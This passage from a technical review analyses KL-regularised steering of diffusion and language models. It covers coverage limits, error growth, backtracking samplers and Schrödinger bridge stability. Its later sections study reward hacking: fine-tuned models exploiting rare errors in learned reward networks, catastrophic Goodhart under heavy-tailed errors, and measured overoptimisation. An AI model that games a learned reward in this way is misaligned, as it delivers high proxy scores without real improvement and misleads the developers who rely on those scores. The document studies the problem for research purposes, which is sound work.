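Coverage of single tokens can be far better than coverage of whole answers. If the optimal model doubles the probability of each of 100 tokens, the token-level coefficient is 2 but C is 2^100, or about 10^30. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm for which the computation needed depends on the token-level coefficient, if the value function has a simple linear form. The hash example also has a token-level coefficient of 2, since the probability of each correct bit rises from one half to nearly one. It remains hard because its value function does not have this linear form.

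Feedback on partial answers can supply the missing information. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses models in which only the last layer learns and each prompt has one correct answer. If the base model gives that answer with probability α, the number of reward queries needed grows as 1/α. When the base model does no better than guessing, this number can grow exponentially with the answer's length in tokens, N. If the reward instead checks correctness after every token, the number grows linearly with N.

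Botta and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a model that outputs random bits must write D zeros. Checking only finished strings takes an average of 2^D × D calls to the model. A perfect checker of partial strings reduces this to 2D. For 20 bits, that is 40 calls instead of 21 million.

However, checking only whether a partial string can still become valid gives the wrong distribution. Suppose a string of two fair random bits must contain a zero. The valid strings 00, 01 and 10 should each have probability one third, but bit-by-bit checking produces 10 half the time. Correct sampling requires the probability that a partial string will become valid, which is called its desirability.

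Coverage also matters in experiments. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models completely failed to learn a target quotation from a sparse reward if they had almost never produced it before training. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small language models on tasks that combine simple skills. Some had mastered every skill but still failed to improve because they never sampled a complete solution. Reinforcement learning became effective after a modest amount of supervised training on combinations of skills.

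Qu also cites experiments in which reinforcement learning taught new combinations of known skills. Coverage can improve during training, perhaps because practice on easier problems makes solutions to harder ones more likely. The lower bounds describe cases in which failed attempts provide no information about where the answer is.

### What the worst cases rule out

Nobody designs real images and texts to encode one-way functions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that people use approximate posterior samplers every day and that these seem to work fairly well. They conclude that any theory of why these samplers work must make assumptions about the data.

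A large β makes every problem easier. Rejection sampling, the keep-or-discard method from the section on language models, is exact for any base model and any bounded reward. On average, it takes at most exp(R_max/β) draws per output, which is about 148 when the reward's range is 5β and about 22,000 when it is 10β. The image experiments described earlier used values of β far too small for this bound to be useful.

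*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) extends its positive result to any convex reward that depends on a few linear features and changes at a limited rate. The method bounds the reward from above with a smooth combination of tangent planes, samples from the resulting mixture of linear tilts, and rejects some samples to correct the difference. The number of planes grows exponentially with the number of features. There is no obvious reason to expect a neural reward model to be convex or to depend on so few features.

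They also show that the choice of penalty affects which rewards are tractable. With a transport penalty on the squared distance each output moves, similar to the one in the section on bridges, concave rewards become tractable, including the negative quadratic.

Their example has two equal clusters at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7, and the reward −0.15(x − 2)². With β = 1, the KL penalty leaves 11% of outputs in the left cluster, now centred near −1.5, and puts the rest near 2. A transport penalty of 0.15 per unit of squared distance moves the whole left cluster to 0, where the base model rarely produces outputs. So the easier computation has a different optimum, which no longer stays within the base model's usual outputs.

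The hardness results show that, if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time procedure can produce samples close to the tilted distribution for every base model with accurate scores and every quickly computed reward. This limit also applies to fine-tuning, because training time counts towards the total. It is consistent with the uniqueness theorem for adjoint matching, since a unique optimum may still take too long to find. Any proof that a method reaches the optimum efficiently must therefore assume something more about the base model and reward.

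In safety applications, the computation that steering requires depends largely on whether it has to find rare outputs or avoid them. In the first section's example, the base model produces a harmful output once in a thousand tries, and each harmful output carries a penalty of 10 points. At β = 1 the coverage coefficient is only 1.001, so rejection sampling discards about one output in a thousand. Avoiding the harm therefore takes almost no extra computation, provided the reward correctly identifies it.

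Exact sampling is much less practical for a prompt to which the base model gives an acceptable answer only once in a million tries. With the same penalty, it takes about 21,500 draws per output, and 98% of the outputs are still harmful. Lowering β makes acceptable answers more common, but the number of draws per output rises towards a million.

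## How small errors grow during generation

Any feasible method only approximates the optimal control, and the model applies this approximation at every step. An error at one step changes the state from which the next step starts, so errors of the same size may barely affect the finished output or may ruin it.

### What engineers mean by stability

Control engineers use "stability" for several properties. A system is Lyapunov stable if it stays close to an equilibrium after a small disturbance, as a hovering drone does after a gust. A stability margin is how wrong the engineer's model of the system can be before this property fails. Continuity means a small change in the control causes only a small change in the distribution of outcomes.

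Lyapunov's definition concerns behaviour over unlimited time. An image sampler stops after perhaps 40 steps and has no equilibrium to return to, so the definition matters little for a single image. It would matter more for an agent that runs for months, such as one that maintains a company's servers. A slight bias at each step could carry that agent further and further from the situations its developers tested it in, unless its control pulled it back.

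The linear-quadratic regulator is the standard optimal controller for a linear system whose state it observes exactly. It keeps the system stable even if the motors multiply every command by a constant, as long as that constant is above one half. This tolerance is called a stability margin. When measurements are noisy, the optimal controller first estimates the state and then applies the same rule to the estimate. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that this combination has no guaranteed stability margins.

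The counterexample has two state variables. Let q be the penalty on deviations relative to the penalty on control, let w be the intensity of the random disturbances, and let the motor deliver m times the intended push. Stability then requires

m < 1 + 1/(fd), with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + w).

A push 6% too strong makes the system unstable when q and w are both 1, and an excess of 0.01% is enough when both are 10,000. The controller is optimal for its model in both cases, so optimality does not imply robustness. Lowering the penalty on control, which corresponds to lowering β, also shrinks the margin for error.

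Doyle's counterexample does not apply directly to a single generation, because a sampler has exact access to its own state, such as a noisy image or the text so far. It applies more closely to an agent that can read a web page but not the database behind it. Doyle concluded that engineers have to test the margins of each design separately.

### The price of a wrong control

Continuity does hold for a finite generation with noise, and an exact formula describes it. Let û be the learned control and u* the optimal one, and let both processes have the same starting distribution and the same noise. The first section's derivation of the control-effort identity applies equally to the difference between these two controls, and gives

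KL(learned paths || optimal paths) = E_learned[ ½ ∫ |û − u*|² dt ].

Tang derives the underlying result, Girsanov's theorem, from first principles in the guide to Schrödinger bridges. The divergence between finished outputs is no larger than the path divergence. When the starting point is fixed, the penalised score is below the optimum by exactly β times the path divergence.

Errors add up over time in this formula instead of multiplying. The formula compares the learned control with the optimal control in whatever state the learned model has reached, so it does not count an earlier mistake again. Two runs with the same random noise, one under each control, may still drift far apart, but the noise keeps the two distributions of paths overlapping.

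The earlier Brownian example, with a linear reward, behaves differently from Doyle's system. If the sampler applies 1.1 times the optimal control, its divergence from the optimal process is only 1% of the optimal process's divergence from the base. But small errors add up across dimensions as well as over time. Over the 65,536 entries of FLUX's noise array, a typical control error of 0.01 per entry for the whole run gives a divergence of 3.3 nats, while an error of 0.001 gives 0.03.

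The sum can also grow without limit as the run gets longer. An agent with an error of 0.001 nats per step accumulates 1 nat of error after a thousand steps and 1,000 nats after a million. Over a run that long, the identity gives no useful guarantee, and a developer would need something like Lyapunov stability to show that the agent stays in familiar states.

The identity also becomes useless as the noise vanishes. An error e in the drift corresponds to an error e/σ in the control, so it contributes ½|e|²/σ² to the path divergence. Under the memoryless schedule with offsets, the same drift error counts about 1,600 times as much at the end as at the start. Without noise, any persistent error makes the path divergence infinite, even if the images look identical. Developers often fine-tune with noise and then sample without it, and the identity does not cover the images they produce. Bounds for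 noiseless samplers depend on the drift's Lipschitz constant L, which limits how steeply the drift varies between neighbouring states. An early error can grow by a factor of e^L over one unit of time, or about 22,000 when L is 10. The smoothness theorems of Han and colleagues control this steepness only under their severe penalty condition.

### Where the error has to be small

The identity averages the squared error over paths of the learned model. Averaging it over optimal paths instead gives the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(optimal || learned). A low error on other data does not bound either divergence.

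Suppose the base model enters some region on one path in a thousand, and the control error there totals 4 nats per visit. If the control is perfect elsewhere, the average error on base-model paths is 0.004 nats. If the fine-tuned model enters the region on half of its paths, its divergence from the optimum is 2 nats. Steering makes such a gap likely because it is meant to take the model to places the base model seldom visits.

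Adjoint matching trains on the model's own paths, so it measures error at the states the model reaches during generation. The size of the error still can't be determined from the loss, because the loss also includes the random variation of the adjoint around its average, and that average equals the optimal control only at the optimum. The *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* saves computation by learning from noised real images instead. The paper notes that this has the same optimum as training on the sampler's own states only when the diffusion model is exact.

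### Errors over a long text

For a language model, the optimal rule multiplies each next-token probability by the desirability of the resulting text and rescales. Suppose a network estimates every desirability to within a factor of exp(±ε). The estimate for the chosen token can be wrong by exp(ε), and so can the rescaling, which makes each token's probability wrong by at most exp(2ε). Over H tokens, the probability of a complete text can be wrong by a factor of

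exp(2εH).

With ε = 0.01 and H = 1,000, this is exp(20), or about 500 million.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues use the same reasoning in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* to bound the shortfall in penalised score by 2βεH, here 20β. The average error is much smaller when ε is small. A text reaches the full factor only if every token is both unlikely and overrated. A typical text contains both overrated and underrated tokens, and their effects largely cancel. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, limits the KL divergence to ½ε² per token.

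| Error ε | Tokens | Largest factor for a single text | Largest KL divergence from the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | e^20 | 0.05 nats |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | e^200 | 5 nats |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | e^2,000 | 50 nats |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | e^1,000 | 125 nats |

Values accurate to 1% would therefore be good enough for ordinary use at this length, but the average gives little assurance about rare harm. The optimal model produces the harmful output discussed earlier once in 22 million tries. A divergence of 0.05 nats does not by itself rule out a model that produces it about once in 210 tries.

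Two examples by Rohatgi and colleagues show how errors accumulate. In the first, the base model writes random letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and an acceptable text contains no *c*. The estimate is correct except that it overrates every text ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. The optimal model uses *a* and *b* equally often, but with a 10% overestimate the decoder chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. This bias is hard to notice in a short text, but over 1,000 letters the total variation distance from the optimum is 0.55. For a text of H letters, the distance grows with ε√H.

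In the second example, the base model writes random bits and each 1 earns a reward, so the optimal model writes 1 with probability 73%. The estimate is correct but arrives one bit late, so the decoder cannot use it to choose the current bit. The decoder therefore reproduces the base model and loses 0.12 nats per bit. The estimate still contains all the necessary information, and a sampler able to revise its last choice could use it.

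Errors do not accumulate if the estimates are consistent, meaning that the value of each partial text equals the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Consistent estimates are the exact desirabilities for a slightly different reward, and the probability of a complete text is wrong by at most a factor of exp(2ε), whatever its length. Nothing ensures that separately predicted values meet this condition. The values implied by a fine-tuned model's probabilities meet it automatically, which may explain why they have worked better for guiding single tokens. But small errors in those probabilities can add up to a large error in the implied value of a long text, so a developer still has to keep the error in that value small.

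### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a sampler called VGB that can delete tokens. It walks at random on the tree of partial texts. At a partial text s, it gives each possible next token the weight p(token|s) ẑ(s + token), where ẑ is the estimated desirability, and gives deletion of the last token the weight ẑ(s). At each step, it stays where it is with probability 1/2 and otherwise picks a move with probability proportional to its weight.

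The target survives errors in ẑ because the walk is balanced. Multiply the weights at each partial text by p(s), the base model's probability of writing s. The move from s to s + token and the move back then have the same weight,

p(s + token) ẑ(s + token).

In the long run, the walk therefore visits each finished text x in proportion to p(x) ẑ(x). If ẑ is exact for finished texts, this product is p(x) exp(r(x)/β), the tilted distribution. Errors in the intermediate estimates affect how often the walk visits partial texts and how long it takes to settle, but not the relative frequencies of finished texts.

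The main theorem assumes that every intermediate estimate is within a factor 1 + ε of the truth. After about H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps, ignoring logarithms, the walk is at a finished text with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). When it is, the text comes from nearly the correct distribution. Repeating the walk until it ends at a finished text takes about H³ steps, and a refinement reduces this to H². Even so, a text of 1,000 tokens takes on the order of a million steps instead of a thousand.

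Backtracking does not avoid the hardness results of the previous section. In the hash example, estimates within a factor of two at every partial string would be enough to reveal the secret. The theorem assumes estimates this accurate, so the difficulty now lies in learning them, and ordinary training does not ensure that accuracy.

A further theorem requires only that the ratios ẑ/z and z/ẑ be moderate on average under the optimal model, but its guarantee is weaker. VGB gives most of the optimal model's typical outputs a probability not too far below the correct one, after a number of steps that grows as H⁵. A small average error under the base model is not enough for any algorithm. Suppose the base model writes random bits, while the optimal model starts every output with H/2 zeros and follows them with one secret string half the time. A network that contains no information about the secret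 string can still have an average error of only 2^(−H/2) on base-model samples, because these almost never start with that many zeros. A small mean-squared error in the logarithm of the values is also insufficient, even when the error is small under both the base and the optimal model.

In experiments with trained value networks, VGB came closer to the optimum than the one-way decoder on the three-letter task, and its advantage grew with length. When a language model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote test cases for Python functions, the error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 70 with VGB and 92 without backtracking, and the test cases were about equally varied. Backtracking also gave more coherent sentences when the task was to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". These outputs are short, and VGB generally needed more computation. The practical version of VGB also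 stops at the first finished text it reaches. The theorems do not cover this stopping rule, which can bias the result.

*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the method to language models that fill in masked tokens. For images, *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (Jeon and Tao, 2026) replaces deletion with renoising, in which the sampler sometimes adds noise to a partly finished image and denoises it again. In a two-dimensional test with badly distorted value estimates, the distance from the target fell from 2.78 after 512 finished samples per chain to 1.07 after 32,768. With exact values, it reached 1.00. Particle methods and gradient guidance kept the wrong proportions between clusters.

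The guaranteed speed is much less encouraging because it is proportional to the smallest value of exp(r/β) when the largest is 1. With ten noise levels and rewards that range over 10β, sampling could take hundreds of millions of updates under this bound, even if the value estimates are exact. For image and robot-planning tasks, Jeon and Tao use a faster search that lacks the sampling guarantee. It found collision-free routes for groups of robots in 85% of cases, compared with 71% for the best competing method, but did worse than two competitors when computation was limited.

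None of these samplers can correct an error in the final reward. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) gives an example in which a majority vote over base-model answers was right, but steering with a poor verifier shifted the samples towards a wrong answer.

### Errors in the base model

The tilted distribution is a tilt of the learned model p, not of the data that p imitates. Write p_data for the true distribution of the data. The two tilted distributions satisfy

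p*(x) / p*_data(x) = constant × p(x) / p_data(x).

Steering therefore preserves every relative error of the base model. If the base model produces one kind of image ten times too often compared with another of equal reward, so does the optimal fine-tuned model. Perfect training towards p* does not correct these errors, because the KL penalty discourages all departures from the base model, including those that would fix its mistakes.

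Tilting can increase the overall error considerably, because it gives more weight to outputs that were rare in the data, so the base model had few examples to learn from. Suppose the data are standard normal and the base model has learned a standard deviation of 1.1. The KL divergence between them is 0.01 nats, which would be hard to see in samples. With the reward 5x and β = 1, the tilted data have mean 5 and the tilted model has mean 6.05. The divergence rises to 0.56 nats, nearly 60 times as large. Halving β raises it to 2.2 nats.

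Base-model errors also weaken the guarantee for renoising. The balance argument assumes that denoising exactly reverses the noising process, which is true only for a perfect diffusion model. Jeon and Tao give a correction factor for the mismatch and prove that omitting it can bias the final distribution. Running the sampler longer does not remove this bias, but the bias shrinks to zero as the mismatch does.

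### Bridges between slightly wrong distributions

A Schrödinger bridge takes two distributions as given, but a developer usually knows them only through samples. Errors in estimating these distributions can change which starting points the bridge pairs with which outputs, especially when there is little noise.

Suppose paths start at (0, 1) or (0, −1) with equal probability and must end at (1, 0) or (−1, 0) with equal probability. The reference is Brownian motion whose variance over the whole path is ν. By symmetry, each start leads to each end half the time. Now rotate the two ends anticlockwise by 0.01 radians, so that the right-hand end is slightly closer to the upper start. The upper start then leads to the right-hand end with probability

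1 / (1 + exp(−2 sin(0.01)/ν)).

This is 50.5% at ν = 1 and 88% at ν = 0.01. In image translation, such a change could translate a user's photograph into a quite different image than before, while the overall distribution of outputs stays nearly the same.

*Stability of Entropic Optimal Transport and Schrödinger Bridges* (Ghosal, Nutz and Bernton, 2021) proves that the pairing converges to the correct one as the end distributions converge to the correct ones, provided ν stays positive and the cost of joining two points is continuous. The squared-distance cost for Brownian motion is continuous. If the cost has a genuine jump, convergence fails for some end distributions. The theorem covers distributions with unbounded support but gives no rate of convergence.

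Eckstein and Nutz (2021), in *Quantitative Stability of Regularized Optimal Transport and Convergence of Sinkhorn's Algorithm*, measure errors by the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They show that, for squared-distance costs, the error in the pairing is at most of the order of the fourth root of the error in the ends. Halving the bound therefore requires making the ends 16 times more accurate. This is very hard for images, because the Wasserstein error of a sample shrinks extremely slowly in high dimensions as the sample grows.

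The constants in the new bounds grow only in proportion to 1/ν, while those in earlier bounds grew exponentially and could exceed e^100 at ν = 0.01. The theorem allows unbounded distributions if their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, while most earlier results required bounded costs. A better exponent holds when the cost is bounded.

*Poisson contingency tables, Gibbs permutations, and entropic optimal transport* (2026) gives explicit constants for densities whose upper and lower bounds are set by M. The squared Hellinger distance between two bridges, which never exceeds 2, is at most 40 log M times the change in the endpoint distributions plus 11M⁵ times the change in the reference process. At M = 10 these factors are 92 and 1.1 million. For Brownian motion on a bounded region, log M grows in proportion to 1/ν, so the bound for a changed reference grows exponentially in 1/ν. A changed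 reference is the more worrying case for fine-tuning, where the reference is itself a trained network. *Scaling limit of Sinkhorn-rescaled Random Matrices via Stability of Static Schrödinger Bridges* (2026) also proves stability under both kinds of change.

Biologists often prescribe the distribution of a cell population at many times, which divides the bridge into m short ones. The noise in each is proportional to 1/m, so the older exponential bounds grow without limit as m increases. Yao, Kim and Schiebinger (2026), in *Quantitative Stability of Many-Marginal Schrödinger Bridge*, avoid this by using the fact that neighbouring distributions are also close together. Their bound on the KL divergence between distributions over paths stays finite as m grows. It requires smooth densities with positive upper and lower bounds on a torus, a space without edges, so it does not cover data that leave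 some regions empty.

Stability theorems also help prove that Sinkhorn's algorithm converges. Each round produces an exact bridge between slightly wrong endpoint distributions, so a stability theorem bounds the error of the whole bridge in terms of the remaining error at the endpoints. Eckstein and Nutz use this to prove convergence for squared-distance costs. *Exponential Convergence of the Sinkhorn Algorithm for the Schrödinger Bridge* (2026) uses a similar estimate for processes that randomly switch between regimes.

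## What a wrong reward does to the result

The errors considered so far keep a model from reaching the tilted distribution. An error in the reward changes the tilted distribution itself, so better training only brings the model closer to the wrong target. If r is the reward that reflects what people want and r̂ is the learned reward that the developer uses, the error is h = r̂ − r. In control terms, the developer has set the terminal cost to −r̂/β instead of −r/β. Training then targets p̂, the base distribution tilted by r̂, instead of p*.

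### Three bounds on the damage

Suppose first that the error is at most ε in either direction for every output. Let J be a model's penalised score under the true reward and Ĵ its score under the learned one. The two differ by at most ε for any model, and p̂ has the highest Ĵ, so

J(p̂) ≥ Ĵ(p̂) − ε ≥ Ĵ(p*) − ε ≥ J(p*) − 2ε.

True penalised performance therefore falls by at most 2ε. Individual probabilities can change much more, because

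p̂(x)/p*(x) = exp(h(x)/β) / E_{p*}[exp(h/β)],

which can be as large as exp(2ε/β). With ε = 0.5, this factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

The shortfall identity gives a better bound on performance when the error is small. The loss J(p*) − J(p̂) equals β KL(p̂ || p*), which is at most ε²/(2β) by Hoeffding's lemma. With ε = 0.5 and β = 1, this bound is 0.125 instead of 1. An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt causes no loss.

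For small errors we can also find the direction of the change. Let f be any property of an output, such as its length or its true reward. If the error grows gradually from zero to h, the average of f changes at a rate equal to its covariance with h divided by β. To first order,

E_{p̂}[f] − E_{p*}[f] ≈ Cov_{p*}(f, h)/β.

Suppose answer lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words, the error h has a standard deviation of 0.2, and their correlation is 0.3. At β = 1, the model's answers become about 6 words longer on average. An error uncorrelated with a property leaves that property's average unchanged to first order. The loss in penalised performance is second-order in the error, about Var_{p*}(h)/(2β).

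The approximation fails once errors are comparable to β. In the three-output example from the first section, overrating C by 0.1 raises its probability from 11.9% to 13.0%, and the approximation gives 12.9%. Overrating C by 3 raises it to 73%, but the approximation gives 43%. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive an exact expression for the true reward lost by using r̂, in which the error appears only through exp(h/β). They conclude that the damage grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, but the exponential applies to the weights, and the loss of true reward can never exceed that reward's range.

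Large errors need a bound of a different kind. Take the shortfall identity, put h in place of r, and drop the divergence that is never negative. For every model q,

E_q[h]/β ≤ KL(q || p) + log E_p[exp(h/β)].

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. The left side is the part of the learned reward that comes from error, in units of β. It is at most the KL divergence from the base model plus the logarithm of the error's exponential moment. The inequality holds for any positive number in place of β, so we can choose the one that gives the lowest bound. If the error is normal under the base model with standard deviation s, a model whose KL divergence from the base model is K nats can gain at most s√(2K) from the error. At 10 nats, this is about 4.5 standard deviations.

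### Accurate on average but wrong on rare outputs

Developers usually know only a reward network's average accuracy. Uehara and colleagues assume that its mean squared error is small over the base model's outputs, which standard learning theory supports. They argue that staying near the base model therefore prevents exploitation of the reward, but this argument fails for rare outputs.

Suppose all outputs have the same true reward, but the network overrates one class of outputs by D. The base model produces this class once in a million tries.

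| D/β | Share of the class under p̂ | KL divergence from the base model | Root-mean-square error on base outputs, in units of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.19 nats | 0.010 |
| 14 | 54.6% | 6.9 nats | 0.014 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 13.8 nats | 0.020 |

The average error barely changes between the first row and the last, but the class grows from a small fraction of the outputs to nearly all of them. A test on 10,000 base outputs would miss the class 99% of the time.

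Two recent theorems bound the damage by the average squared error, and the example shows how little they guarantee here. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, combine several cheap rewards to imitate an expensive one. They prove that KL(p* || p̂) is close to Var_p(h)/(2β²) when β is large. In the last row of the table this formula gives 0.0002 nats, and the true divergence is 6.2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove for bounded rewards that the loss of true reward is at most

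C × (standard deviation of r) × (root-mean-square error),

where both averages are over base outputs and C depends on β. Suppose the rare class is really worth 1 point less than other outputs, but the network scores it 20 points higher. At β = 1 the model loses almost the full point, so C must exceed 47,000.

Such an error is plausible because the training comparisons would almost never include the class. Monteiro Paes and colleagues add that comparisons record which answer is better but not by how much, so the error can grow without limit even if the network fits every comparison perfectly.

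A trained model may still avoid the class because its own samples never contain it, as with the hidden strings in the section on computation. The developer is then protected because training has not reached the optimum. This protection is unreliable, since methods that follow the reward gradient can move towards a class they have never sampled, and a chain of slightly overrated outputs can also lead there.

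### Errors with heavy tails

The Donsker–Varadhan bound is useless if the exponential moment is infinite. The moment is infinite at every β when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty also fails when the error is heavy-tailed.

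Their construction raises the probability that the learned reward exceeds a threshold t to c/t, and leaves all other proportions unchanged. The mean learned reward rises by at least about c, because every output above the threshold scores more than t. The KL divergence is about

(c/t) log( (c/t) / P(r̂ > t) ).

If the learned reward has a heavy tail, a new model can raise its mean by a fixed amount with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Suppose the base model's learned reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and the new model raises that probability to 10/t by exploiting an error in the reward. At t = 1,000, the new model exploits the error in 1% of its outputs, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it does so in one of every 100,000 outputs, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. The mean learned reward rises by about 15 in both cases. If the true reward has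 a light tail, such a small divergence barely changes its mean, so almost none of the increase in learned reward is a real improvement.

Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Z is infinite in this case, so the tilted distribution does not exist. The useless models are therefore one high-scoring family among many, and training will not necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think a fixed KL budget would probably lead training to the useless models, because making rare exploits more extreme raises the learned reward without adding much divergence.

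The result reverses if the error has a light tail and is independent of a true reward that has no upper limit: the average true reward then grows without limit as β falls. For example, let the true reward and the error be independent normal variables with variances v and s². Tilting raises the true reward by v/β and the error by s²/β, so the developer sees an inflated gain, but the true reward still rises at every β. The true penalised score changes by (v − s²)/(2β), so it falls below the base model's score if the error varies more than the true reward.

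This result requires the error to be independent of the true reward. In a counterexample from the same paper, the true reward is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Although the error averages zero at every level of true reward, strong selection mostly favors outputs whose true reward is between −1 and 1, so the true reward levels off at 1 or below.

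To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward networks, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger network's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller one's for 30,000 random token sequences. The larger network's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The best sequence found by an automated search scored 2.24, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03.

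These tests suggest light tails, but they measure the learned reward rather than its error, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Texts of limited length also have a highest reward, so a heavy tail can only describe the range of rewards a model can reach. Even light tails would not show that the KL penalty is enough, because Kwa and colleagues expect the error to depend on the true reward. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

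### Measurements of overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means that further training raises the learned reward while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements were too expensive, so they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward network of 6 billion parameters. The gold network labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy networks, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold network.

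With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).

Both curves rise and later fall. The group chose the first curve using data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the result of an experiment with 60,000 samples per prompt, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly learned anything.

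If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the gold score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues concluded from the decline that something else was wrong with the proxies. A one-dimensional example shows how little it takes. Let a feature z be standard normal under the base model, let the learned reward be z, and let the true reward be z − z²/10. Tilting moves the average of z to 1/β, and the true gain is

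√2 d − 0.2 d²,

which has the same form as the curve for best-of-n. It peaks at 12.5 nats and returns to zero at 50. On base outputs, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.99.

Gao and colleagues found that, at a given divergence, adding the KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping earlier. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO.

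Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a given amount of preference data allows a developer to go. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, no method can gain more than

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2fM) } ),

where f is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M normal draws is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average.

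The bound suggests a KL budget of about log(fM), which is at most 13 nats for 300,000 comparisons. More data helps slowly, since increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit from data by only 37%.

In the experiment, a gold network with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. Proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained and then tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The tests used best-of-n and also reweighted the answers by exp(r̂/β), which measures the tilted distribution directly rather than a network's approximation of it. The highest gold score grew in line with √log M, and this curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, however, log M fitted about equally well.

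The theory treats every answer as unrelated to the others, so it leaves out how a reward network generalises, the source of systematic errors. It also puts an upper bound on the gain but does not predict the decline. The experiment cannot show much about rare exploits, because if a given kind of exploit appears in one in a million answers, a pool of 8,192 has less than a 1% chance of containing one.

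A method that raises the learned reward more efficiently need not help the user, since it also exploits errors in that reward more efficiently. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gain in learned reward at the optimum is exactly β[KL(p || p̂) + KL(p̂ || p)], which they estimate from base outputs alone. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n nearly reached this optimum at every KL divergence, while reinforcement learning with PPO or GRPO stayed well below it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n but peaked at a higher gold score.

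Sargood and colleagues steered a fast ImageNet generator towards text prompts. They used a vision-language reward network with 7 billion parameters as the true reward, and steered with four rewards that take less compute: HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore and CLIP. Their method, MARTINI, fits a combination of these rewards to a small number of true-reward scores for each prompt. The table gives the absolute difference in mean true reward between the steered images and the tilted distribution p*, averaged over seven combinations of image class and prompt.

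| Reward used for steering | Distance from the target's mean true reward |
|---|---|
| None | 7.51 |
| Equal mixture of the four | 2.73 |
| Best single reward, chosen from 32 numerical scores | 2.57 |
| Best single reward, chosen from 128 rankings | 2.04 |
| MARTINI, fitted to 128 rankings | 1.71 |
| MARTINI, fitted to 32 numerical scores | 1.27 |

Even an imperfect reward removed most of the gap. But Sargood and colleagues chose the steering strength for each method by comparing its images with references that the expensive network had scored. A developer without such references would not know when to stop increasing the strength. In their experiment with a language model, steering harder with the best single reward left the distribution of true rewards further from the target than it was without steering.

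### An adversary who changes the reward

The KL penalty also has an interpretation as insurance against a wrong reward. By the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, an error h can add at most β KL(q || p) to the score of a model q if it satisfies

E_p[exp(h/β)] ≤ 1.

The error h = β log(q/p) satisfies this condition and adds exactly that amount. The penalty is therefore the most reward that an adversary limited to such errors could take away, and the penalised score is the lowest true reward consistent with them. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) prove this for general decision problems in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, and work out the adversary's options for a wider family of penalties. So a model that maximises the penalised score is the best choice against this adversary.

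In the three-output example at β = 1, the worst error overrates C by 2.48 points and B by 0.48, and underrates A by 0.52. All three outputs then have a true reward of 0.52, so the expected true reward equals the penalised score however the model divides probability among them.

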